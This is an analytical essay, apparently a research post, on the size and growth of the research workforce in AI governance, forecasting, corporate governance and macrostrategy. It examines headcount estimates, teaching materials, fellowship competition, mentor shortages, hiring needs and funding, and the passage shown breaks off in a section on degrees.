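
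## How many people work in the four areas

Probably only a few hundred people do full-time research in the four areas, so Stein-Perlman was right that there were few. The number depends on which organisations one includes and which of their staff count as researchers. A headcount also doesn't measure how many people know a field. In AI governance, for example, it includes people who are still learning the field and leaves out those who can follow it but don't have a job in it.

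### The count from September 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed public count. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person working full time, or several people working part time whose hours add up to the same amount.

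McAleese used Google searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, and got some data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he called an "intuitive guess" at how many people there worked on AI safety. He added up these guesses, more than a hundred in all, to get his totals.

McAleese posted the analysis on two forums, with slightly different figures. The Effective Altruism Forum version lists 45 non-technical organisations and 489 FTEs. The text of the LessWrong version gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table below it still lists 45 and 489. He had told commenters that he would add organisations they thought were missing, which probably explains the difference. Only the 489 figure can be broken down further.

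The commenters mainly objected that the count is too low. One thought it left out dozens of organisations doing at least some work on AI safety. Another said it missed Chinese institutes and university researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations. The non-technical table also omits IAPS, which runs one of the main fellowships, and RAND, a large American research institute that has published work on AI and human extinction. The table includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

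Some counts are too high as well. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A researcher there replied that the figure covered a broad range of work on ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to governing very advanced AI.

One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since his previous count, and that he seemed to keep finding organisations he had missed. The commenter suggested the true number of technical researchers might be 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's latest estimate. McAleese agreed he had added organisations but said a change of method had also raised the earlier figures.

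### How fast the number is growing

In 2022, McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Growth from 100 to 500 non-technical FTEs in three years is 71% a year, but he reports only about 30%. For technical FTEs, his two estimates imply growth of 26% a year, and he reports 21%.

The gap comes mostly from how he reconstructed the past. In the 2025 analysis, he assumed that every organisation had always had its current number of staff. By that method, the 25 non-technical organisations in his table that existed by 2022 had 294 FTEs that year, almost three times the estimate he made at the time. Growth since then would be only about 18% a year, all of it from new organisations. He also fitted a straight line to the non-technical figures. On a straight line, percentage growth falls every year, so 30% can only be an average over the period since 2010.

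The 71% figure is no more reliable, because McAleese became less strict about whom to include. In the comments on his 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he called five people a good conservative estimate for the Leverhulme Centre, though it had 21 research fellows. His figure for the centre later rose from 5 to 25, mostly because he changed how he counted.

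The true growth rate is probably between 18% and 71%. GovAI reports that its staff grew from around 30 to 40 during 2025, or by a third. Its research team grew faster, from 11 to 17, and it hopes to add another 25% to 50% in 2026. McAleese also found that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar had risen from 45 in 2022 to over 300, but anyone can add that label without changing what they work on.

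*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, published in January 2023, put the number of people working directly on existential risk from AI at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. This is the best figure for the time of Stein-Perlman's post, in which he asked, ten months later, why there weren't more people in the four areas. About a quarter of the 400 worked on strategy and governance research or on advocacy, so the four areas together had roughly 100 people, including the advocates.

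Nobody seems to have published a comparable count in 2026. In an article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, rather than tens of thousands. He also mentions a newer estimate that 80,000 Hours commissioned but hasn't released. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. These writers are presumably counting different groups, and none of them gives a separate figure for governance.

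### From 489 people to the researchers in each area

Most of McAleese's 489 non-technical FTEs aren't researchers in the four areas. The next table sorts them by type of employer. He classed the AI Futures Project as advocacy, but it is best known for forecasts such as *AI 2027*, so the table puts it with the research organisations.

| Employer | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Government bodies (the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart) | 85 |
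| Advocacy organisations | 74 |
| AI companies (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | 20 |
| A funder (Open Philanthropy) and a group that supports whistleblowers | 20 |
| Research and governance organisations | 290 |

The 290 still include managers, event organisers and finance staff. Good figures are available only for GovAI, which had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, including 17 on the research team. It also supported 15 visiting research scholars during the year. If the research team didn't include the scholars and they were all there at once, GovAI had 32 researchers. Researchers therefore made up between 43% and 80% of its staff.

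The following table applies that range to the other organisations, each assigned to its main area. AI policy includes every organisation that doesn't clearly belong elsewhere, a total of 230 FTEs. The low estimate for policy counts only a quarter of the staff at four institutes with broad interests: the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The last column doubles the high estimate, in case the list misses half of the researchers.

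| Area | Organisations | FTEs | Researchers | If the list misses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | GovAI, CSET and about 20 others | 185 to 230 | 80 to 185 | 370 |
| AI forecasting | Epoch AI, AI Futures Project, Transformative Futures Institute, AI Impacts | 32 | 14 to 26 | 50 |
| AI corporate governance | SaferAI, AI Lab Watch | 15 | 6 to 12 | 25 |
| Macrostrategy | Forethought, Center on Long-Term Risk | 13 | 6 to 10 | 20 |

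This gives 105 to 230 researchers in total, or about 465 if the list misses half. The figures for the smaller areas depend on how teams are classified. GovAI has a team that studies how AI companies manage risk, and counting it under corporate governance instead of policy could increase the corporate governance figure by half or more. McAleese counted five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but another count from 2025 gives 12 researchers there. Using that figure would nearly double the high estimate for macrostrategy, to 18.

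Even so, three of the four areas probably have a few dozen researchers each at most. A single new organisation would make a large difference in those three. Epoch AI accounts for over 60% of the forecasting staff in the table.

### Who should count

Adding the OpenAI and DeepMind policy teams would more than double the number of people counted in corporate governance. Including them seems reasonable because they help decide how their companies handle safety. But much of their work is private, and some of them may spend their time on lobbying or public relations, so they may add little to published research.

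Government staff are similar. McAleese's largest entry, with 50 people, is the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Few of them would call themselves researchers, but they probably know more about how the Act works in practice than most people who write about it. They are at the frontier of AI policy in the sense that they can follow it, even if they never publish.

Trainees also add noticeably to the headcount in a field this small. GovAI's 81 fellows in 2025 each worked for three months, which adds up to about 20 full-time equivalents, more than its permanent research team.

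Including university scholars changes the count most. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post, estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Its author assumed that only some of their work bore on safety, and that this part was 80% less useful than work aimed directly at the dangers of very advanced AI. Even with these discounts, the academics' estimated contribution was about as large as that of dedicated safety researchers.

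Several readers disagreed. One thought the discount should be much larger, because people working on something else are unlikely to solve the central problems by accident. That reader guessed that the dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work by value. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well covered just because many academics study animals.

The objection is strong for technical safety but weaker for governance. A law professor who studies how courts assign liability for dangerous products may never have thought about existential risk, but her conclusions could apply to AI companies with little change. Counting everyone like her could easily bring the number of people in AI policy into the thousands. But Stein-Perlman was asking about work focused on existential risk, and most of these scholars wouldn't know the literature on it.

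A better count would need a definition that other people could apply. For example, a 2026 report on the US workforce by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates people who build AI systems from those who use AI tools in other jobs and those whose tasks AI could change. CSET then uses a trained classifier to find the first group in job advertisements. Researchers could do the same for AI governance, though many of its jobs are fellowships or informal positions that employers may not advertise in the usual way.

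### Compared with other fields

The four areas are tiny compared with a whole discipline under any of these definitions. The highest estimate above is 465 researchers. In the year to June 2024, 58,131 people earned research doctorates from American universities, more than 100 times as many.

In a reply to a commenter, McAleese put the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, at about 3,000 on site and 15,000 collaborators elsewhere. These figures came from ChatGPT with web search and are only rough, but they suggest that one part of physics has many times more researchers than all four areas combined. Jones's model predicts the reverse for a field that is equally promising and easier to learn.

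The commenter compared AI safety with work on climate change, citing an official estimate of 690,900 full-time equivalents in "green jobs" in the UK in 2023. Most of those aren't research jobs, as another reader pointed out, so the comparison makes AI governance look even smaller than it is.

AI research as a whole has also grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 69,290 papers accepted at ten major conferences from 2020 to 2025. NeurIPS accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. Only 2.5% of the 69,290 were at conferences on ethics and society. These figures can't give a ratio of researchers, because they count papers, and governance researchers often publish reports instead of conference papers. One of McAleese's commenters guessed that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, governance may be growing no faster.

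A whole discipline may be the wrong comparison, however. Collins and Evans put the number of scientists in a controversy at a dozen or so, so the 20 people working on macrostrategy wouldn't be unusually few if they all studied one narrow question. But macrostrategy covers many questions. If they split into groups to study AI welfare, the concentration of power and the settlement of space, each group would have only a handful.

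### Whether there are too many researchers

Stein-Perlman's question suggests that more people should be doing this research. In a 2025 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who ran a small advocacy organisation in Washington argues instead that AI governance already has too many researchers for the number of advocates.

He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and counted 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, Epoch AI and his own staff of ten, whom he expected to lose their jobs soon for lack of funding. He didn't publish the list of names, so others can't easily check his count.

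In McAleese's table, research and governance organisations have 290 FTEs and advocacy organisations have 74, a similar ratio of nearly four to one. But some of the governance organisations also lobby, so the real ratio is probably lower. The American count of researchers is almost as high as McAleese's worldwide estimate of 230 before doubling, which suggests that McAleese missed many researchers.

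The advocate argues that research changes what AI companies do only if someone persuades a government to act on it. He compares researchers to surveyors, saying that one is well worth having for a thousand builders but five can't do much for a single carpenter. He ranks work by how far it is from changing companies' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly, lobbying for it is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on a draft is three, and general theorising is four. He thinks most current research is three or four steps away, and that only 10% to 20% of people in the field should be drafting laws.

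He had evidence that basic information wasn't reaching politicians. In December 2024 he met staff from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, which they could have been told without any new research. He also considered the objection that researchers do some advocacy themselves, but even assuming that they spend 10% of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, he got a ratio of about 180 to 65.

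The comparison with building is the argument's weak point, because everyone knows what a finished house looks like, but people disagree about which AI policies would reduce the risk and which might make it worse. The advocate answers that almost any rule would be better than none, and someone who accepts that should want more advocates. But someone who thinks a badly designed licensing law could entrench a few careless companies has a good reason to want more research first. Research can also serve advocates in many countries at once, so the number of advocates outside America matters too.

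His argument applies less well to the other three areas. A forecast or a macrostrategy paper may be four steps away from a law, but it can help people decide which law to want, or whether to work on laws at all. Those areas also have far fewer researchers, so macrostrategy could still need more even if AI policy has enough.

McAleese thought the large scientific projects showed that a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major problem. Another commenter agreed that this might be enough but thought having too few people was much worse than having too many. Neither explained how to work out the right number. The headcounts show that there are few researchers, but deciding whether there are too few requires estimating what one more researcher would achieve, compared with what the same person could do as an advocate or a civil servant.

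## Whether poor teaching materials keep people away

Stein-Perlman thought so few people were at the frontier because the teaching materials were poor. Normal fields have textbooks, syllabuses and literature reviews, which he called "awesome for learning quickly", but the four areas had little beyond introductions. If that was the obstacle, it should have been quick to remove. He thought he could make a passable 100-hour reading list for each area in a day, or a good one in a week.

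On his own figures, though, the time saved can't explain much. A great reading list cuts the hours for one area from 300 to 150. If people share a fixed total of rewards over 35-year careers, saving 150 hours of training makes a field only about 0.2% larger. Someone who can read for only two and a half hours a week would gain more, finishing in about 14 months instead of 28. But poor materials could keep many people away only if they did more than waste time, for example by making beginners give up or never start.

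### Research debt

Stein-Perlman linked his post to *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay by the machine learning researcher Chris Olah. It compares learning a subject to research level with climbing a mountain. People take pride in the climb, but it could be much easier if earlier researchers had built paths. Research debt is the work those researchers left undone in explaining and organising ideas.

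In the essay, the total effort of communicating an idea is a + bN, where a is the author's effort to explain it, b is each reader's effort to understand it, and N is the number of readers. With many readers, it is worth increasing a to reduce b. By Stein-Perlman's estimates, a good reading list takes about 40 hours to make and saves each newcomer 100, so it saves time overall even if only one person uses it. Ten newcomers would need 3,000 hours without the list and 2,040 with it, including the time to make it.

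LessWrong's *Distillation and pedagogy* quotes the essay's four forms of research debt: poor explanations, "undigested" ideas that nobody has polished, bad terms and notation, and noise (more papers than anyone can easily filter).

Someone who wants to know whether responsible scaling policies can make AI companies safer will run into most of these problems. The terms vary between companies. OpenAI, for example, calls its version a Preparedness Framework. As an example of noise, Stein-Perlman's *Lab governance reading list* describes a newsletter it recommends as "everything, too long".

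The arguments also need to be explained clearly. One commenter on the list distinguished two kinds of criticism. A critic might accept OpenAI's framework in general but think its threshold for high-risk autonomy is too high. Another might think the whole approach will fail because the policies are too vague, companies will weaken them, competition will force companies to break them, or companies only want to look safe. The commenter listed these last objections in one sentence, but they need different evidence. A reader can see that a policy is vague by reading it, but can only learn whether a company keeps its promises from how it behaves. A newcomer has to work this out alone unless somebody writes an account that takes the objections one at a time.

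Olah and Carter call that kind of writing distillation, and say it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They doubt that one person can distill a whole field in a textbook, because there are too many ideas to polish. A reading list takes much less work, but it mainly helps people choose which papers to read, and doesn't make those papers easier to understand.

### Why better lists were missing

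Stein-Perlman asked why there weren't better lists beyond the introductory level. Will Aldred replied that there was probably no good reason. As far as he knew, it was nobody's job to make them, and the few people who could either hadn't thought of it or were too busy with their own research. Stein-Perlman was one of those few, and he had more valuable things to do for the next several weeks. His 2024 lab governance list has a section on OpenAI because BlueDot needed the list for a session and wanted to focus on that company.

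Olah and Carter had reached a similar conclusion about research in general. They thought researchers had more to gain from new results than from explaining, and that people who wanted to specialise in explaining had no career path and got little credit. They didn't think many good researchers wanted their work to look difficult. Part of their remedy was *Distill*, the journal that published their essay. The index in ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists volumes from 2016 to 2021 and none since, so the remedy doesn't seem to have lasted.

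List-makers also get little feedback. Stein-Perlman said he almost never knew who used his lists. Aldred told him that the two 2023 lists, on AI policy and on what AI companies should do, had been helpful, and that he had recommended the policy list to three or four people. Aldred had read or skimmed the items that were new to him, about half the total, and thought this was probably a better use of his time than the alternative. He guessed that the lists had helped a few people a lot rather than many people a little, and that this was the right aim.

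This is good evidence that the lists were useful, but Aldred already knew half of the readings, so he was hardly a newcomer. Simnegar and Townsend, who were closer to the intended audience, said only that they would like such a list.

### Knowledge that outsiders can't find

Stein-Perlman thought the lack of research project ideas was even worse than the lack of reading lists. One public collection he knew of was "super out of date", and GovAI's document of project ideas for its fellows was private. He also thought that not knowing what other researchers were working on was a problem, and that it should be easy to fix. He knew of one attempt, which had failed for reasons he didn't understand.

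Even his public *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* (2023), another version of his policy list, credits a private list for some of its sources. In a comment on it, the researcher Matthijs Maas told him that a draft review of the governance literature was fine to share publicly.

This gives people with contacts an advantage. Suppose a student wants to study how countries could check that a rival isn't secretly training a dangerous model. The question might appear on a public list with no note that two institutes are about to publish on it, or that somebody tried the obvious approach last year and gave up. A friend at one of the institutes could tell her this in five minutes, and she could apply for a fellowship with a better project. A student without such a friend might do all the recommended reading and still propose something that others have already finished.

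Better papers would only partly solve this. Olah and Carter point out that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, often because the improvements wouldn't count as a publication. People may also avoid writing things down because they are still deciding what they think or don't want to embarrass a government contact.

Courses can provide some of the missing contacts. BlueDot Impact says its founders set up reading groups at Cambridge because they wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 but couldn't find where to start and had few people to talk to. In its *Who we are*, one graduate says they met a future collaborator through the course's Slack workspace. Another reports "being able to hold my own in AI governance conversations" with experts. That sounds like interactional expertise, but BlueDot chose the testimonial, and nobody asked the experts whether they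 agreed.

GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024) and its summer counterpart describe what each group of fellows worked on, information that used to be hard to find. The summaries appear after the fellowships end, so they are less useful to someone who wants to avoid duplicating work in progress.

### What has appeared since 2023

There are now at least two textbooks. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) covers the field for the French Center for AI Safety. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, from the Center for AI Safety in the US, is the textbook for a course developed by the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. Its stated aim is to be accessible to students and practitioners. Both books are introductions. According to a funding page for the *Atlas* on Manifund, the book's governance chapters are for general readers, while the core is for students who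 want more technical depth.

Maas's draft seems to have become *Advanced AI governance*, a long literature review that sorts past and recent research into problems, options and proposals. This is closer to what Stein-Perlman said was missing. The *Canadian AI Policy Course* also starts beyond the basics, with BlueDot's governance course as the minimum background. Other materials present the same introductory content in new ways. For example, the slides in Nie (2024), *AI Governance*, from a course at Sciences Po in Paris, accompany BlueDot's 2023 readings.

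The supply of research questions has improved more. In *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, Anderljung and von Knebel collected 78 at GovAI, on subjects from shareholder activism to whether governments will nationalise AI. Partnership on AI has 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones about governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Eighteen open research questions for governing advanced AI* gives a near-term goal for each question, which should help beginners who don't know how to start. In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson explain why each of their themes might matter and summarise past work on it.

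A newcomer who picks a question from one of these lists also relies on its authors' judgement of what matters. Barnard and Robertson say they focus on what seems most important to Barnard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is an agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants countries to build the means to halt frontier AI development and then agree to halt it. Someone who thinks such an agreement is impossible would probably choose different questions.

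So Stein-Perlman's complaint about project ideas is largely out of date, at least for AI policy, the subject of most of these questions. His complaint about teaching materials still partly holds, because most of the new ones are for beginners and none is a textbook on forecasting or macrostrategy.

### What happened to people who took courses

There is little published evidence that people have used these materials to reach the frontier. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* reports about 150 university students a year and more than 550 in other training programmes, but not what any of them did next.

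BlueDot has published more, mostly about its technical course. Adam Jones reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) that 67% of participants attended the eighth session. The table shows how many submitted a project, for which they had about 20 hours.

| Start of course | Submitted a project | Submissions judged high-quality | Participants with a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
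| February 2023 | 17% | Not given | Not given |
| March 2024 | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% | 28% |

Jones tentatively credited the latest improvement to changes in the project phase. BlueDot had kept people in the same groups, given them templates and examples, and asked them to set goals. Participants also said discussions made them do the reading. If he is right, many people need deadlines and company as well as good materials, and would not finish a reading list alone.

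Jones thought participants learned the field's main ideas very well but did less well at research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, where most went from "poor" to "okay". This is his own impression of a technical course, but it is what one would expect if a course can teach people to follow a field much faster than it can teach them to contribute to it.

The organisers of an earlier alignment course, held in 2022, later checked what the 342 people they had accepted were doing. Only 18 had been working on AI safety at the start, but 123 (36%) were by 2024. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had already wanted to when they applied. The organisers believed that most of the other 20 would not be working in it without the course. The course cost £440 a student, or about £7,500 for each of those 20, which is cheap if the organisers are right.

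However, the result provides little evidence that good materials matter. The organisers describe the 2022 curriculum as a static list of readings with a few open-ended discussion prompts, and say they didn't know whether anyone did the reading. Perhaps a basic list is enough for motivated people, or perhaps most of them would have entered the field without it.

BlueDot Impact's current claim is harder to interpret. The organization says it has more than 10,000 alumni and that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. If that rate applied to all alumni, about 2,500 would have landed such roles. BlueDot's Dewi Erwan estimates that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well, so its graduates would make up nearly the whole field. The 25% probably covers only some courses, or includes jobs that Erwan wouldn't count.

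An evaluation specialist has criticised the 25% figure because BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the number. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who didn't take part. She suggests comparing applicants who only just got in with those who just missed. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, objected that this method would leave out the best participants, when the top three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without a programme.

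Such a comparison at BlueDot could also help separate the effect of its materials from that of the rest of the course. More than 100 local groups already use its curricula, so people it rejects can do the same reading. If accepted applicants did much better than those who just missed, the likely reasons would be the discussions, the contacts and the certificate rather than the reading.

### Better materials and a larger field

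If poor materials kept people away, more people should have started contributing as the materials improved. The number of people working on non-technical AI safety grew by somewhere between 18% and 71% a year from 2022 to 2025. But in those years, after ChatGPT's release, governments also set up AI safety institutes and donors paid for many new jobs and fellowships. Thomas-Walters estimates that talent programmes alone have received at least $70 million. The headcounts are too rough to show whether growth sped up after a particular textbook or course appeared. The growth could also have led to better materials, since a larger field has more students and more money to pay someone to write for them.

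Comparing the four areas doesn't settle the question either. AI policy has the most courses and lists of questions, and by far the most researchers, while macrostrategy has no textbook and probably at most about 20 researchers. This is consistent with poor materials keeping people away, but governments and companies also have more reason to employ someone who understands AI law than someone who studies the settlement of space.

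BlueDot has 10,000 alumni, while the four areas have a few hundred researchers. Many of the alumni took technical or biosecurity courses, but the gap still makes a lack of introductions an unlikely reason for the shortage today. A lack of intermediate materials or a lack of jobs could still explain it. The few people who get past the introductory level on their own should find work easily if materials are the obstacle, but struggle to find it if jobs are.

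## Whether jobs, mentors, money and credentials keep people away

Far more people want to work in AI governance than can find a place in it. Fellowships are the usual way in, and two of the main ones turned down more than 99% of their applicants in 2025.

### Applicants and places

GovAI received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. It took 81 fellows, 125% more than the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants. MATS is mainly a technical programme but also has governance tracks, and it breaks down its summer 2026 applications by track in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

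| Programme | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |
| IAPS, 2025 | Over 5,600 | 29 | 193 |
| MATS, policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 26 |
| MATS, technical governance | 373 | 20 | 19 |
| MATS, all tracks | 2,203 | 126 | 17 |

The MATS tracks overlap, because applicants could choose several, and someone who chose policy may have got a place in a technical track.

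The table overstates how many people are competing. GovAI ran three fellowships in 2025, so one person could apply more than once, and many of its applicants probably applied to IAPS as well. Applying also takes much less effort than reading for 300 hours, so some applicants may know very little about AI policy and mainly want three paid months in London or Washington.

MATS's figures give some idea of how many applicants are good enough for the program. A language model first screened out people who clearly didn't meet a minimum standard, and 90% passed. After further scoring, 804 people could apply to particular mentors. The mentors gave 519 of them a work test or interview and put 189 on their ranked lists, and 126 got offers. MATS therefore had about four good applicants for each place if everyone who reached a test or interview was good enough, and 1.5 if only the people on the ranked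 lists were. Four is probably too high, because the tests and interviews are meant to identify people who aren't good enough, and 1.5 is probably too low, because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank ten people.

So there still seem to be more capable people than places, but the surplus is much smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. If only one in 100 of GovAI's applications came from someone who could do good research, that would still be 180 applications for 81 places.

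*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, uses "near misses" for rejected applicants who would have been a good fit if the programme had had room. The post analyses rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Almost all the letters encouraged people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. The author worries that good people will give up on the field. Many of the letters came from rejected applicants, and the author had received some too, so the post isn't neutral evidence of how good those applicants were. But at least one programme, the Horizon Career Accelerator, seems to agree that some of the people it rejects are good. It invites the best of them to a workshop in Washington, pays all their expenses and puts them on lists of promising candidates.

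Competition like this is normal in research. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships*, the EU's postdoctoral fellowships recently drew a record number of applicants, and the success rate fell sharply. But those applicants have already completed a doctorate, which takes 10,000 hours or more, and universities paid many of them a stipend during it. Established fields can therefore have too few jobs and still have plenty of people at the frontier. AI governance has few paid positions in which people can learn, which may reduce the number who ever reach the frontier.

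### Too few supervisors

A fellowship place requires a supervisor as well as a stipend. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior people was a major bottleneck, especially for technical organisations. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Employers who can't train people have to hire those who need little training, so talented juniors stay out of the field even when there is money to pay them. Only a few of the interviews were about governance, so this is weaker evidence for the four areas than for technical research.

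MATS's own programme fits this account. It has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, or little more than one fellow per mentor. If each mentor took two, MATS could admit about 80 more people, which is more than the 63 who were on its waiting list. Presumably the mentors don't have time for a second fellow.

GovAI's growth is the best evidence that supervisors can handle more people than the interviews suggest. GovAI more than doubled its number of fellows in a year while its research team grew by only about half, and it planned to take around 100 fellows in 2026. But each fellow may now get less attention instead, which one could check by comparing the fellows' work from the two years.

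If the 300 hours of reading in Stein-Perlman's estimate were enough to prepare people to direct research, the field could train a new group of supervisors every few months. But employers complain that supervisors are scarce, which suggests that 300 hours brings people to the frontier only in the sense that they can follow the work. Learning to judge which projects are worth doing, and to help someone else do one, takes much longer.

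### What employers say they need

Employers in AI governance were already describing shortages around the time of Stein-Perlman's post. In a small set of interviews from that period, every organisation wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals. This work requires judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and knowing exactly what an official would need to do to carry it out, and few people can do both.

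Some of these employers thought that junior researchers put too much effort into learning who was working on what, and why. This knowledge was useful but easy to pick up, so many employers gave it little weight. They preferred people who knew more about the world, such as how a government makes policy or how the United States has regulated cybersecurity. Several juniors also needed to write better. The employers' views partly support Stein-Perlman, since they agreed that a newcomer can get to know the field quickly, but a newcomer who does so gains knowledge that employers don't find scarce.

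Two years later, the picture was similar. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports on a survey that he and Benjamin Todd carried out among leaders of AI safety organisations. Several of the 38 said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give people enough knowledge of AI for any job outside technical research, provided they were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. One to three years was also plenty for someone with a background in policy. The leaders found it hardest to hire:

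- people who could be great chiefs of staff
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know about AI

A BlueDot course takes 25 to 40 hours, while one to three years of work takes 2,000 to 6,000 hours. So by the employers' account, nearly all the preparation is experience that has nothing to do with AI. Barnes was writing to encourage job hunters, and he doesn't say how many people he meant by "several". Still, if employers had thought the reading was the hard part, they would probably have put it on the list.

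The hiring managers and others whom MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates didn't know which government agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Candidates could look some of this up, but the interviewees thought much of what matters in policy work, such as when to raise a proposal and how to work with people from both parties, comes only from experience. They preferred placements in congressional offices or agencies to policy projects done in isolation.

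BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a demand for people who can take charge of work without much help. Candidates could demonstrate this ability through either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. The roles that employers most want to fill may not be research roles. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers among those most in demand. GovAI set up the track because it saw an "urgent demand" for them.

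Organisations can complain of a shortage of talent while rejecting thousands of applicants because they are short of experienced people, not beginners. In its call for autumn 2026 applications, MATS describes reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, though it had offered places to fewer than 6% of its summer applicants.

These surveys cover only employers who exist. If nobody will pay for macrostrategy, no hiring manager will report a shortage of macrostrategists, however useful they would be. Employers may also be wrong about what they will need. When a commenter asked how well MATS's 2024 hiring report had held up, the new report's author replied that he hadn't formally checked.

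The demand for beginners may fall further. MATS's interviewees expected AI to take over much of the routine technical work within two to five years, and said senior engineers already got more out of AI tools because they noticed when the code was bad. The same could happen in AI policy, where a junior researcher's first job is often to summarise laws and reports. If it does, fewer jobs will give people the experience that employers want.

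### Money

The largest funder in the field is probably Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving had given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". The money went to universities, nonprofits and individuals, and a good part of it presumably paid for technical research, so the four areas received much less than that.

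GovAI's accounts give a rough idea of how many people such sums could support. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and about 60% of that went on staff. It had an average of roughly 35 staff and the equivalent of 20 full-time fellows, so it spent about $215,000 per person, including the one-off cost of fitting out an office. At that rate, $100 million a year would support around 465 people, nearly as many as McAleese counted in all of non-technical AI safety.

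That is a fair amount for a field of this size, but small by the standards of academia. In one round, the EU put €404 million into 1,610 postdoctoral fellowships across all subjects.

The money also comes from few places. GovAI and MATS both thank Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Transformer adds that US federal funding agencies have little interest in alignment research. A researcher may struggle to find funding for a question that these three funders consider unimportant. This would matter most in macrostrategy, because no government department or company has an obvious need for the results.

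Low pay could keep people out even where there are jobs. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers fellows $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000 for three months of full-time work, equivalent to $72,000 and $96,000 a year. AI companies pay technical staff far more. Transformer estimates that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

The pay evidently doesn't put off beginners, since IAPS has nearly 200 applicants for each place. It is more likely to put off the experienced people whom employers say they can't find. A machine learning engineer who could build better forecasting models would have to give up a lot of money, as would a senior partner at a law firm, but a philosopher interested in macrostrategy probably wouldn't. So pay explains the shortage of forecasters and senior policy researchers better than it explains the tiny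 number of people in macrostrategy.

Stipends for beginners are a small expense by comparison. Another 100 IAPS fellows would cost $1.8 million in stipends, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving had spent. The fellows would also need supervisors, offices and, afterwards, jobs, which cost much more. GovAI hires research fellows on two-year contracts, so a funder who wants to turn trainees into researchers has to commit for years.

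### Degrees and references

On 31 January 2024, less than three months after asking why so few people were at the frontier, Stein-Perlman announced that he had left his job at AI Impacts and was looking for work in AI governance. He had dropped out of college to work on AI safety, thinking at the time that a degree mattered mainly to people who didn't know his work and to bureaucratic institutions such as universities and governments.

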